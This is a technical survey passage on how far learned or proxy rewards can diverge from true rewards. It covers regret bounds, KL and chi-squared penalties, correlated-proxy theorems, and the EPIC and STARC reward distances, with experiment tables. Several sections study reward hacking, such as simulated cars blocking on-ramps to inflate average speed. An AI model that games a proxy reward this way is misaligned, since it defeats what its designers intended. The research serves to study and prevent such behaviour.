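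This suggests training the reward model on differences between responses to the same prompt, even when the data contain a numerical score for each response, because differences remove the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. Lee and colleagues find that training on differences is not always better. Fitting the scores directly can give lower regret if the model can represent the full score and the data contain few pairs of responses with different true values, because it also uses information from comparisons across prompts.

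They tested both methods on 1,000 prompts, using linear scorers trained on a small language model's hidden states to predict labels from three existing reward models. With at least 64 labelled responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave lower regret than the other method for all three sources of labels. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The improvements are modest, and the experiment compares two training methods rather than two distances, but the results support measuring error within each prompt.

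### When greedy training needs no pessimism

Most training of language models on human preferences is not pessimistic in the sense above. It fits a reward model to comparisons, then maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, where the KL divergence is the average logarithm of w over the policy's own responses. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses an online version that repeatedly collects comparisons on the current policy's responses and refits the reward model. If we give the response that the fitted reward ranks highest after each round, the total expected regret stays below a constant however long training continues. For a fixed dataset from the reference policy, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

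These results are compatible with the case for pessimism because they rest on stronger assumptions. The set of candidate reward functions must contain the true one, and under every candidate the best response must beat all others by at least some fixed margin. In the example with 1,001 responses, errors can raise the estimated reward of a rare response by at most about 0.45 and lower that of the best response by at most 0.01. If every other response is truly at least 0.5 worse than the best, greedy maximisation still picks the best response, so the regret is zero.

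Coverage still matters, but here the KL penalty provides it. If all fitted rewards lie between −B and B, and the weight on the KL penalty is 1/η (here η is a constant, not an occupancy measure), then the ratio w between the new policy and the reference policy stays between e^(−2ηB) and e^(2ηB). Every response that the reference policy gives can therefore still appear in the data. However, with B = 5 and η = 1, the upper limit is about 22,000, so the fixed constant in the theorem could be very large. Kang's regret is defined for the top-ranked response, not the randomised policy that collects the comparisons, so a deployed model that samples from that policy can keep losing reward after the ranking is correct.

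### Correlated proxies

All these bounds require the two rewards to be on the same scale. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) remove this requirement by using correlation to measure how well the rewards agree. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive in the usual way.

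Standardising both rewards under a reference policy, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, gives Z for the true reward and Ẑ for the proxy. The correlation r is the average of ZẐ over the reference policy's states and actions, and the proxy counts as correlated if r is positive. A new policy's average Z, written g, is its gain over the reference policy in average true reward per step, measured in standard deviations. Its average Ẑ, written ĝ, is the corresponding gain in proxy reward.

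The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is Ẑ − rZ. Under the reference policy it has mean zero and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Under the new policy its mean is ĝ − rg, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far a mean can move when the distribution changes:

ĝ − rg ≤ √((1−r²)χ²).

Rearranging this gives the theorem:

g ≥ (1/r) · (ĝ − √((1−r²)χ²)).

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 4, the subtracted term is √(0.19 × 4), or about 0.87, so the proxy gain must exceed 0.87 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any true gain. The same inequality shows that no policy with χ² = 4 can have a proxy gain above 2, so a little more than the top half of the possible positive proxy gains guarantee a true gain. For a given χ², the largest guaranteed gain falls as r falls, even though the factor 1/r rises.

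The correlation does not limit errors on transitions that the reference policy never makes. The theorem accounts for these errors through χ², which is infinite for a policy that makes such a transition. For learned rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a mean squared error of at most 10% of the true reward's variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9, when both are measured under the reference policy.

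The theorem suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1−r²), where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The pessimistic objective is almost the same, but subtracts e√χ² instead. Both penalties multiply the size of an error on the data by the policy's distance from the data.

The guarantee concerns improvement over the reference policy, though. A policy's regret is the reference policy's regret minus that improvement. A policy that copies the reference policy has χ² = 0 and satisfies the theorem without improving anything. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the guaranteed gain is never positive. The penalty can still prevent reward hacking, which they define as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

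### Penalties on actions and penalties on occupancy

The χ² in the theorem compares occupancy measures, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. In a long task, a slight change in actions can lead to very different states. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a controller gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Its actions stay close to those of the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is a correlated proxy and a policy that improves the penalised objective while losing true reward. For a language model that gives a single response to each prompt, comparing occupancy measures gives the same divergence as comparing action probabilities.

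Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so the experimenters trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates log w. They compared the penalties in five environments, with five runs each. The table gives the median true reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
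|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it without a penalty gave a far worse result than the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by keeping other cars off the highway. The occupancy penalty prevented this loss in every environment, but the remaining regret varied. The penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task.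 In the gridworld, it beat training on the true reward, which can happen because realised regret depends on the optimiser as well as the reward.

The form of the divergence mattered less than where it was measured. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24. For the language model, χ² did only slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81), though its results varied less between runs. The experimenters also chose the strength of each penalty by the true reward it produced, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

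### The worst reward consistent with a correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the problem around. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, find the one under which a given policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. The worst case has an exact formula, which gives

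g ≥ rĝ − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − ĝ²).

We can explain the terms geometrically by treating the two standardised rewards and the change in the policy's distribution, w − 1, as vectors. The change has length √χ², and ĝ is its component along the proxy. The rest of the change is perpendicular to the proxy and has length √(χ² − ĝ²). In the worst case, the true reward points against this perpendicular part as much as the correlation between the two rewards allows.

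Both theorems guarantee a positive true gain under the same condition. When r = 0.9 and χ² = 4, the proxy gain must exceed about 0.87. Above that threshold, the exact formula guarantees a larger true gain. For example, it guarantees 0.77 instead of 0.70 when the proxy gain is 1.5. A simpler version, which leaves out the −ĝ² and subtracts √((1−r²)χ²) from rĝ, is also valid but raises the threshold to about 0.97.

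In experiments on the same five tasks, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those from the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and their true returns were competitive. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the policies were trained on the worst case. More usefully, the experiments showed that the original method estimated w poorly. Its policies still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should be infinite, because the second network had received too few updates to detect them. Training that network more thoroughly reduced these visits considerably. The error bound that Liu and colleagues prove for the estimated ratio shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

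The correlation is also unknown in practice. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But the set of possible true rewards depends on the assumed correlation, so a good worst-case return at the chosen value does not guarantee a good return if the actual correlation is lower.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL limit

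The choice between KL and χ² matters most when a few rare responses have enormous errors. Suppose that the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and that the error exceeds t with probability q under the reference policy. Build a new policy that behaves like the reference policy with probability 1 − p, and with probability p gives one of the responses whose error exceeds t. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most p · log(1/q). With a KL limit of k, we can therefore set p = k/log(1/q), and the contribution of these responses to the proxy reward is at least

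p · t = k · t/log(1/q).

If q falls exponentially with t, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t and this quantity stays bounded. If q falls more slowly, the error has a heavy tail and the quantity grows without limit. The true reward does not change, because the new policy selects responses only by their error.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1, and the KL limit is 1. At t = 1,000, q is one in a billion and p is about 0.048, so the contribution is at least 48. At t = 1,000,000, it is at least 24,000. A very high proxy reward with a small KL divergence is then no evidence of true improvement. The tail doesn't have to be infinite, since capping the errors at a few thousand would still leave a contribution of 48.

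A χ² limit is much stricter here, because the χ² divergence of the new policy is about p²/q. With a limit of 4, the policy at t = 1,000 can give the extreme responses with a probability of only about 0.00006, so they add less than 0.1 to the proxy reward. More generally, errors can raise the proxy reward by at most √χ² times their standard deviation, which is about 1.7 in this example. This bound is useful only if the error has a finite variance, which it would not have if the probability fell as t⁻² or more slowly.

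### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

Penalties keep the policy near the data. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's responses as training continues would move the data towards the policy, but human labels are expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead reweights the old comparisons.

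Their argument assumes the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, so where it is accurate depends on how it is trained. The usual method makes it as accurate as possible on responses from the initial policy. The parameters that fit best for a later policy are generally different, so more data from the initial policy does not fix the problem. If the reward model could represent the preferences exactly, as Kang assumes, the same parameters would be best for both policies and the argument would not apply.

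The correction multiplies the training loss on each pair of responses by the product of the two responses' ratios w. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy. This targets the second sum in the regret bound, the overvaluation of the policy that training chose, but poor coverage then increases the number of comparisons needed. Part of the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons. If the current policy is ten times as likely to give some responses as the policy that produced the training pairs, weights can reach 100. Keeping that part of the bound unchanged would then take 10,000 times as many comparisons as with weights of 1.

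In a small two-dimensional task, the method worked as the theory suggests. A reward network with four hidden units was accurate near the initial policy but misleading further away, and standard training stalled. Refitting the network with the full weights let training get close to the optimum in three stages.

For language models, the experimenters could not use the full weights because their variance was too high. They raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014 (the ratios for whole responses can be far larger). They also changed the KL penalty to measure the distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the initial one. In place of human judgement, they used a large reward model to compare the trained model's summaries with reference summaries. With a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 62.9% for standard training to 73.6%,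 averaged over three runs. With a different model of 1.5 billion parameters, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run.

A further test, with one run per variant, separated the two changes. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further from the initial one under the old reward model, and at most one-third from correcting the reward model's errors.

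## EPIC, a distance that ignores shaping, scale and dynamics

The coverage bounds apply to one environment at a time, because a policy's occupancy measure depends on the transition function. But people may want to reuse a learned reward function after the environment has changed. If a wall moves or a robot starts to slip, new transitions become possible and different policies may become optimal. A comparison restricted to the old transitions leaves out the rewards for the new ones.

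Gleave and colleagues therefore wanted a distance that does not depend on the environment's dynamics. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) uses only the two reward functions, the discount factor and distributions that the experimenter chooses. The distance is zero between any two rewards that differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, which are harmless in every environment. S'-redistribution can produce a positive distance because it is harmless only for particular transition probabilities.

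Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models learned with different methods or data, and trusting models more if they fall in a larger cluster, because several methods arrived at similar results. This only works if the methods don't share a mistake, as they might if they all learned from the same people.

### The canonical reward

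To remove shaping, choose a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Let g(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action comes from D_A and the next state comes from D_S. Let ḡ be the average of g over D_S. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γg(s') − g(s) − γḡ.

EPIC computes the average g as if the agent could jump from s to any state, whatever its action. It therefore needs no transition function, but it also evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that their values are inaccurate.

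Now add the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, and let m be the average of Φ over D_S. Each part of the canonical reward changes as follows.

| Part | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γg(s') | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −g(s) | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γḡ | −γ²m + γm |

The changes add up to zero. The Φ(s') terms in the first and second rows cancel, as do the Φ(s) terms in the first and third, and the last row removes the remaining constants. The canonical reward is itself a shaped version of R, so canonicalisation does not change which policies are optimal.

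As an example, suppose an agent moves between two states, X and Y. It has two actions, "go to X" and "go to Y", and γ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in Y and 0 for each step that ends in X. A shaped copy uses a potential of 0 in X and 10 in Y. With uniform D_S and D_A, the rewards are:

| Transition | True reward | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
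| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The shaped copy has the same canonical reward as the original for moving from X to Y, although the two rewards look quite different because staying in Y earns nothing in the copy. For the copy, g is 5 in X and −5 in Y, so the canonical reward for the move is 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, as it is for the original.

The choice of D_S and D_A does not affect this cancellation, but it does affect how much a wrong reward on one transition changes the canonical rewards of others through g. With 32 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and uniform distributions, an error of 1 on one transition changes the shaping that canonicalisation adds by at most about 0.008. If D_S and D_A put all their weight on one state and one action, an error of 1 on the corresponding self-loop could change that shaping by 1.95. Gleave and colleagues therefore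 recommend broad distributions.

### The Pearson distance

EPIC next draws transitions from a coverage distribution D and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so rewards of R and 10R now agree perfectly. The EPIC distance is

D_EPIC = √((1−ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 when ρ = 1, about 0.71 when ρ = 0, and 1 when ρ = −1. In the two-state example, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in X is at distance 1 from the true reward. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each change of state is at distance 0.71, because its canonical form is uncorrelated with that of the true reward.

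The square root in EPIC's distance, √((1−ρ)/2), makes it a pseudometric. Without it, the triangle inequality can fail. Suppose three canonical rewards, viewed as vectors, point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Then 1−ρ is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair but 1 for the outer pair, which is more than the sum of the other two. With EPIC's formula, the distances are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.71, and the inequality holds.

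The square root also makes small disagreements look larger. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

### A regret bound for unseen environments

Gleave and colleagues prove that for finite environments

J(π*) − J(π̂*) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC/(1−γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward under the coverage distribution D. The coverage coefficient K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither π* nor π̂* makes any transition with more than K times its probability under D. If D leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no finite K is large enough and the bound does not limit regret.

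Uniform coverage of all transitions avoids this problem in every environment with the same states and actions, but K can then be as large as |S|²|A|. D gives each of the |S|²|A| transitions a probability of 1/(|S|²|A|), while a policy in a deterministic environment may be certain to make one particular transition at some step. K must then equal the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 4,096 with 32 states and four actions. If each action in each state has only one possible next state, restricting D to possible transitions reduces K to 128, but the bound may then not apply to an environment with different dynamics.

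The 16 is the product of two factors of 4. The proof first divides each canonical reward by its root-mean-square size. The root-mean-square difference between the results is 2D_EPIC, so the average absolute difference is at most 2D_EPIC. By the same argument as for the C_max bound, the regret under the rescaled true reward is at most 2K/(1−γ) times this average difference, and so at most 4K · D_EPIC/(1−γ). Undoing the rescaling multiplies the regret by the root-mean-square size of C(R), which is at most 4‖R‖₂ because C(R) is a sum of four terms, each no larger than ‖R‖₂.

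These steps are loose, so the bound is often too large to be useful. In the two-state example, suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each change of state. The optimal policy for the proxy alternates between X and Y. Starting from X, its true return is 5.3 instead of 10, so the regret is 4.7. With uniform coverage, K is 8 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.71, so the bound is 640. The distance would have to fall below about 0.011, which requires a correlation above 0.9997, before the bound ruled out losing the entire return of 10.

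Skalse and colleagues also point out that the theorem's step from correlation to root-mean-square difference requires the coverage distribution to match the one used for canonicalisation, with states, actions and next states drawn independently. But Gleave and colleagues draw transitions from a policy's trajectories in most of their experiments. Subtracting each canonical reward's mean under D before rescaling extends the proof to this case, and is harmless because a constant is a form of shaping. The same argument then gives a bound of 4Kσ · D_EPIC/(1−γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical true reward under D. This bound is also tighter in the example, at 113 instead of 640.

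In continuous spaces, the ratio K is usually infinite, because a policy may keep to a thin path that has zero probability under the coverage distribution D. Gleave and colleagues prove a different bound for this case, which assumes that the rewards change at a limited rate and replaces K with a measure of how far D must be moved to match the policies' transitions. They also show that, with adequate coverage, regret tends to zero as the EPIC distance does.

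Skalse and colleagues extend the finite bound from optimal policies to any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return. But the bound still scales with the size of R rather than with the range of true returns, so a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small worst-case regret.

A large EPIC distance does not imply a large regret either. If every action leads to a randomly chosen state and the reward depends only on the next state, all policies have the same return, so the regret is zero even for two unrelated rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) describes something similar in practice, where EPIC separated one method's learned rewards from those of the other methods, though the resulting policies were quite similar. This is a weakness when predicting regret in one known environment, but the difference between the rewards could still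 matter if the environment changes.

### Correlating returns, and searching for the nearest equivalent reward

Few methods existed for comparing reward functions directly, so Gleave and colleagues built two baselines. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the total returns of trajectories under the two rewards. It quantifies a common informal check, a scatter plot of returns under both rewards. ERC is attractive because return is what a policy maximises. It also needs no canonicalisation if every episode starts in the same state and never ends, because shaping then shifts every return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which does not affect a correlation.

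Shaping can change the ERC distance when the starting state varies. Suppose there are two equally likely starting states, and two rewards whose returns are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean from either starting state. Their ERC distance is 0.71. If we shape both rewards with a potential of 10 at one starting state and −10 at the other, the same policies remain optimal, but the shared shift dominates both sets of returns. The correlation rises to 0.99 and the distance drops to 0.07. If we reverse the sign of the potential for one of the rewards, the distance rises to almost 1.

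The other baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches for the scaled and shaped copy of one reward that has the smallest average error against the other reward. It then divides this error by the smallest error achievable with a reward of zero. In theory, the result lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on scale or shaping.

NPEC is not always symmetric, however. Gleave and colleagues give an undiscounted example with two states, neither of which the agent can leave. The first reward is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second reward is 1 in both. Halving the first reward leaves an average error of 0.5 against the second, so the distance from the first to the second is 0.5. Rescaling the second reward never brings its average error against the first below 1, so the distance in the other direction is 1.

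The more serious problem is that NPEC is hard to compute accurately in large environments, where finding the best shaped copy means training a neural network to represent the potential. If the optimiser stops early, its error is too high. NPEC divides one such error by another, so the estimate can be too high or too low. In simulations of a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a hopping robot (Hopper), many estimates exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1.

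### Tests on hand-designed rewards

In small gridworlds, EPIC distance can be calculated exactly. The Path and Cliff rewards share an optimal policy when every move succeeds but not when the agent may slip, and their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. EPIC therefore detects a difference that a policy trained in the deterministic grid would not reveal. The distance alone is not enough to predict regret in the slippery grid, because regret there depends on how often the agent slips. A sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version of it had a distance of exactly zero, although their values look unrelated.

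PointMass is a continuous task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to try to reach the origin. Gleave and colleagues compared five rewards for it. Two are sparse rewards that give 1 near the origin, one with a penalty for large accelerations and one without. Two more are shaped versions of these, and the fifth is minus the distance from the origin. The EPIC distance between each sparse reward and its shaped version was below 0.001. For such an equivalent pair, NPEC gave 0.58 because its optimiser did not find the right potential, and ERC gave 0.56 because the agent's starting position is random.

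The table gives the time that each method took for 25 comparisons, along with the width of its widest 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small samples | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full samples | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
| Training policies, three seeds per reward | 4.1 hours | not applicable |

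The paper's main text lists NPEC at 31 hours, so its exact time is unclear, but it was the slowest method either way. The full version of EPIC evaluated rewards about a billion times, because it canonicalises each of 32,768 transitions by averaging over another 32,768 samples. The small version used 4,096 transitions and 4,096 samples. The small version's error is small compared with most of the distances of interest, so EPIC can take far less compute than training a policy.

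ERC captured a similarity between behaviours in Hopper that EPIC missed. The EPIC distance between any reward for running and any reward for backflipping was about 0.71, whereas ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of movement. The total reward over an episode can reflect this shared direction even if the rewards for individual transitions are uncorrelated.

### Learned rewards in PointMaze

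In a more demanding test, Gleave and colleagues examined whether the distance predicts the outcome of training a policy on a learned reward. They learned four rewards for PointMaze, a task that involves steering around a wall to a goal. One came from regression on the true reward's values, and another from comparisons between short trajectory segments. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one depending only on state and the other on both state and action.

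They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using three coverage distributions. The first came from a policy that takes random actions, the second from an expert policy that heads for the goal, and the third from a mixed policy that switches between the two with a probability of 0.05 per step. They then trained new policies on each reward, with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in an altered maze. The wall in the altered maze is in a different position, so a policy from the original maze runs into it.

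| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
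| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside for now, the two rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. The distances came only from transitions in the original maze, so the result for the altered maze supports the case for a distance that doesn't depend on the dynamics.

The EPIC distances also changed little with the coverage distribution. Each learned reward's largest distance was less than twice its smallest, and the four rewards always ranked in the same order. NPEC distances varied much more. The state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based reward was under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. For ERC, the same ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

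Under mixed coverage, the distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of 0.99 for the comparison-based reward, 0.67 for the state-only AIRL reward, and −0.60 for the other AIRL reward. The policy trained alongside this last reward behaved well despite the negative correlation.

### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make these distances fail. It gives too much reward only near one state on the far side of the wall. The random policy rarely reaches that state, and the expert policy does not need to go there. The distances therefore place Mirage close to the true reward with random coverage, and make the two almost indistinguishable with expert coverage.

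This does not contradict the regret bound, because a policy that stays near the mirage state makes transitions that are extremely rare in the data, so any valid coverage coefficient would be enormous. The experimenter cannot see this from the distance, though the confidence interval gives a slight hint. Under random coverage, the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.035, a relative error of more than 100%, compared with less than 1% for every learned reward. The estimate depends heavily on whether a few samples land near the mirage state.

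Mixed coverage exposed the flaw by raising the distance to 0.397, about the same as for the state-only AIRL reward. The expert policy often takes the agent around the wall, and the random policy then makes it wander, so the data include the mirage state much more often. This is a good argument for mixing policies, but the mixture worked because the agent could reach the mirage state by wandering from the expert's path. If the mirage state had been somewhere that neither policy led, the distance would probably have stayed small.

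Simply spreading the samples out did not help. Gleave and colleagues drew every component of the state and next state independently from a normal distribution, which covers a wide area but mostly produces impossible jumps. Mirage's distance was only 0.00006. Restricting the agent to a small square away from the goal gave a distance of 0.00003.

On the small square, EPIC also gave a large distance to a reward that trained good policies. The regression reward's distance was 0.705, close to what we would expect from an unrelated reward, although policies trained on it did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Across the four deliberately poor coverage distributions tested, the paper reports one change in EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards, but its results show two. The AIRL rewards also traded places when the data came from a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.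 EPIC is therefore robust to moderate changes in coverage, but not to coverage that misses the important transitions.

### How much a ranking of four rewards can show

In the original maze, the order of the EPIC distances matches the order of the returns. A random ranking of the four rewards would match one time in 24. But the difference between the top two returns, −5.47 and −5.57, is well within the noise. Their 95% intervals are −6.26 to −4.70 and −5.90 to −5.26. The experiment therefore shows only that EPIC separated two good rewards from two bad ones, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

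The results from the altered maze do not support a finer ranking. The comparison-based reward produced better policies than the regression reward there, although it was about twice as far from the true reward. It also produced better policies than the true reward (−5.04 against −6.59, with non-overlapping intervals). A learned reward can be easier to train on than the true one, and a distance from the true reward cannot predict that advantage.

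The nine seeds are repeated training runs on the same reward, so they make each return more precise but don't add to the four rewards being compared. For AIRL, the experimenters learned five rewards and kept the one with the highest true return. They also graphed rewards saved partway through learning, which adds more points. Distance and regret fell together in these graphs, but rewards from the same learning run are not independent tests.

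Under random and mixed coverage, ERC and NPEC rank the four learned rewards in the same order as EPIC, so the experiment also doesn't show that EPIC predicts returns better than they do. The evidence for preferring EPIC is how it handles shaping, its speed and its stability across coverage distributions.

Differences in training data may explain part of the gap between the good and bad rewards. The regression and comparison-based rewards were learned from fresh samples of a coverage distribution, so the distance was computed on the kind of transitions they had been fitted to. AIRL instead learned from expert demonstrations. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that rewards learned from comparisons can fail in the same way as the AIRL rewards if the comparisons come from a policy trained alongside the reward. In HalfCheetah, training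 that policy for longer between rounds of labelling raised its own return but lowered the returns of new policies trained on the finished reward. They suggest that the comparisons had become concentrated on successful behaviour and so gave little guidance to a policy at the start of training.

### Larger tests

Skalse and colleagues provide a much larger sample, though from small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with optimal-policy regret relative to the range of returns. The correlation fell to 0.052 when they kept EPIC's canonical rewards but compared them by largest error, with a different rescaling, so the method of comparison matters a great deal.

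The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower EPIC distance from the true reward as a sign of a better reward model, but a recent test on realistic reward functions gives reason for caution. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a program trains policies on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The paper measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward for four such systems, with ten seeds and five rounds, on ten robot-arm tasks and four locomotion and reaching tasks.

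All four systems wrote rewards that were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On the robot-arm tasks, their average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the rewards the systems wrote, distance did not predict how well the trained policies performed. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks. The rewards also did not move towards the reference as the systems improved them. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance rose significantly in 10 of the 40 combinations of system and task, and fell significantly in only one.

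Several features of the test would hide a relationship. Its transitions came only from a competent policy, the kind of coverage under which Mirage looked perfect. It included only the best reward from each round, so very bad rewards were mostly absent. The robot-arm tasks were scored by the policy's success rate, whereas regret is the return lost under the reference reward. And since training runs were limited, a reward that made learning easier could score well despite being far from the reference. The result is therefore compatible with EPIC's regret bound, which concerns optimal policies, but it does count against using EPIC to choose between reward functions that are all reasonable, especially when coverage is narrow.

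## STARC, a distance built on the ordering of policies in one environment

EPIC ignores the transition function, which is useful information when the environment is fixed. A large EPIC distance therefore need not mean a large regret. Skalse and colleagues show that the distance can be large even between two rewards that order policies the same way in every environment.

Suppose two reward functions are nonzero only when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. The first gives 1 if the action leads to X and 0.5 if it leads to Y, and the second gives 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. Both always rank policies by how often they take that action in that state, so the regret is zero. But the two rewards differ by more than shaping and scale, so their EPIC distance is positive.

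A small EPIC distance can also be misleading, because a shared S'-redistribution term can make the EPIC distance between two rewards small even when they disagree, just as a shared shaping term can with L2 distance. Adding such a term to two opposite rewards lowers their EPIC distance from 1 to 0.1 if the term is ten times as large as either reward and uncorrelated with them after canonicalisation. The worst-case regret is still 1.

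STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the transition function to avoid both problems.

### Canonicalise, rescale, compare

A STARC distance first applies a canonicalisation function c to both rewards. This function must be linear, may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and must map two rewards to the same output exactly when they differ only by those changes. In the environment with 32 states and four actions, canonicalisation leaves only the 96 dimensions that can affect how policies compare.

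The second step divides each canonical reward, c(R), by its size, n(c(R)), where n can be any norm (a measure of length) on the canonical rewards. Canonical rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor therefore become identical. A reward that gives every policy the same return has a canonical form of zero, which this step leaves unchanged.

The last step is to measure the distance between the two rescaled rewards, using any norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between two non-zero rewards.

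The easiest canonicalisation to compute is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Choose any policy π and let V(s) be its expected return from state s onwards. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s),

where S' is a next state drawn from the environment's transition function. The averaging removes S'-redistribution. To see that shaping disappears too, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. V(s) falls by Φ(s), so the terms in V cancel the added terms exactly.

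The VAL reward for an action is its advantage, which is what the agent gains by taking that action once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Under this reward, π has a return of zero and every other policy's return is its gain over π.

In the earlier example with states X and Y, γ is 0.9 and the true reward is 1 for each step that ends in Y. If π moves at random, its value is 5 in both states, so VAL gives 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 for going to Y and −0.5 for going to X. If π always goes to Y, its value is 10 in both states, and the canonical rewards are 0 for going to Y and −1 for going to X. Both versions of VAL are valid, although they produce different vectors.

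VAL needs only samples of transitions and an estimate of V, though errors in that estimate carry over into the distance.

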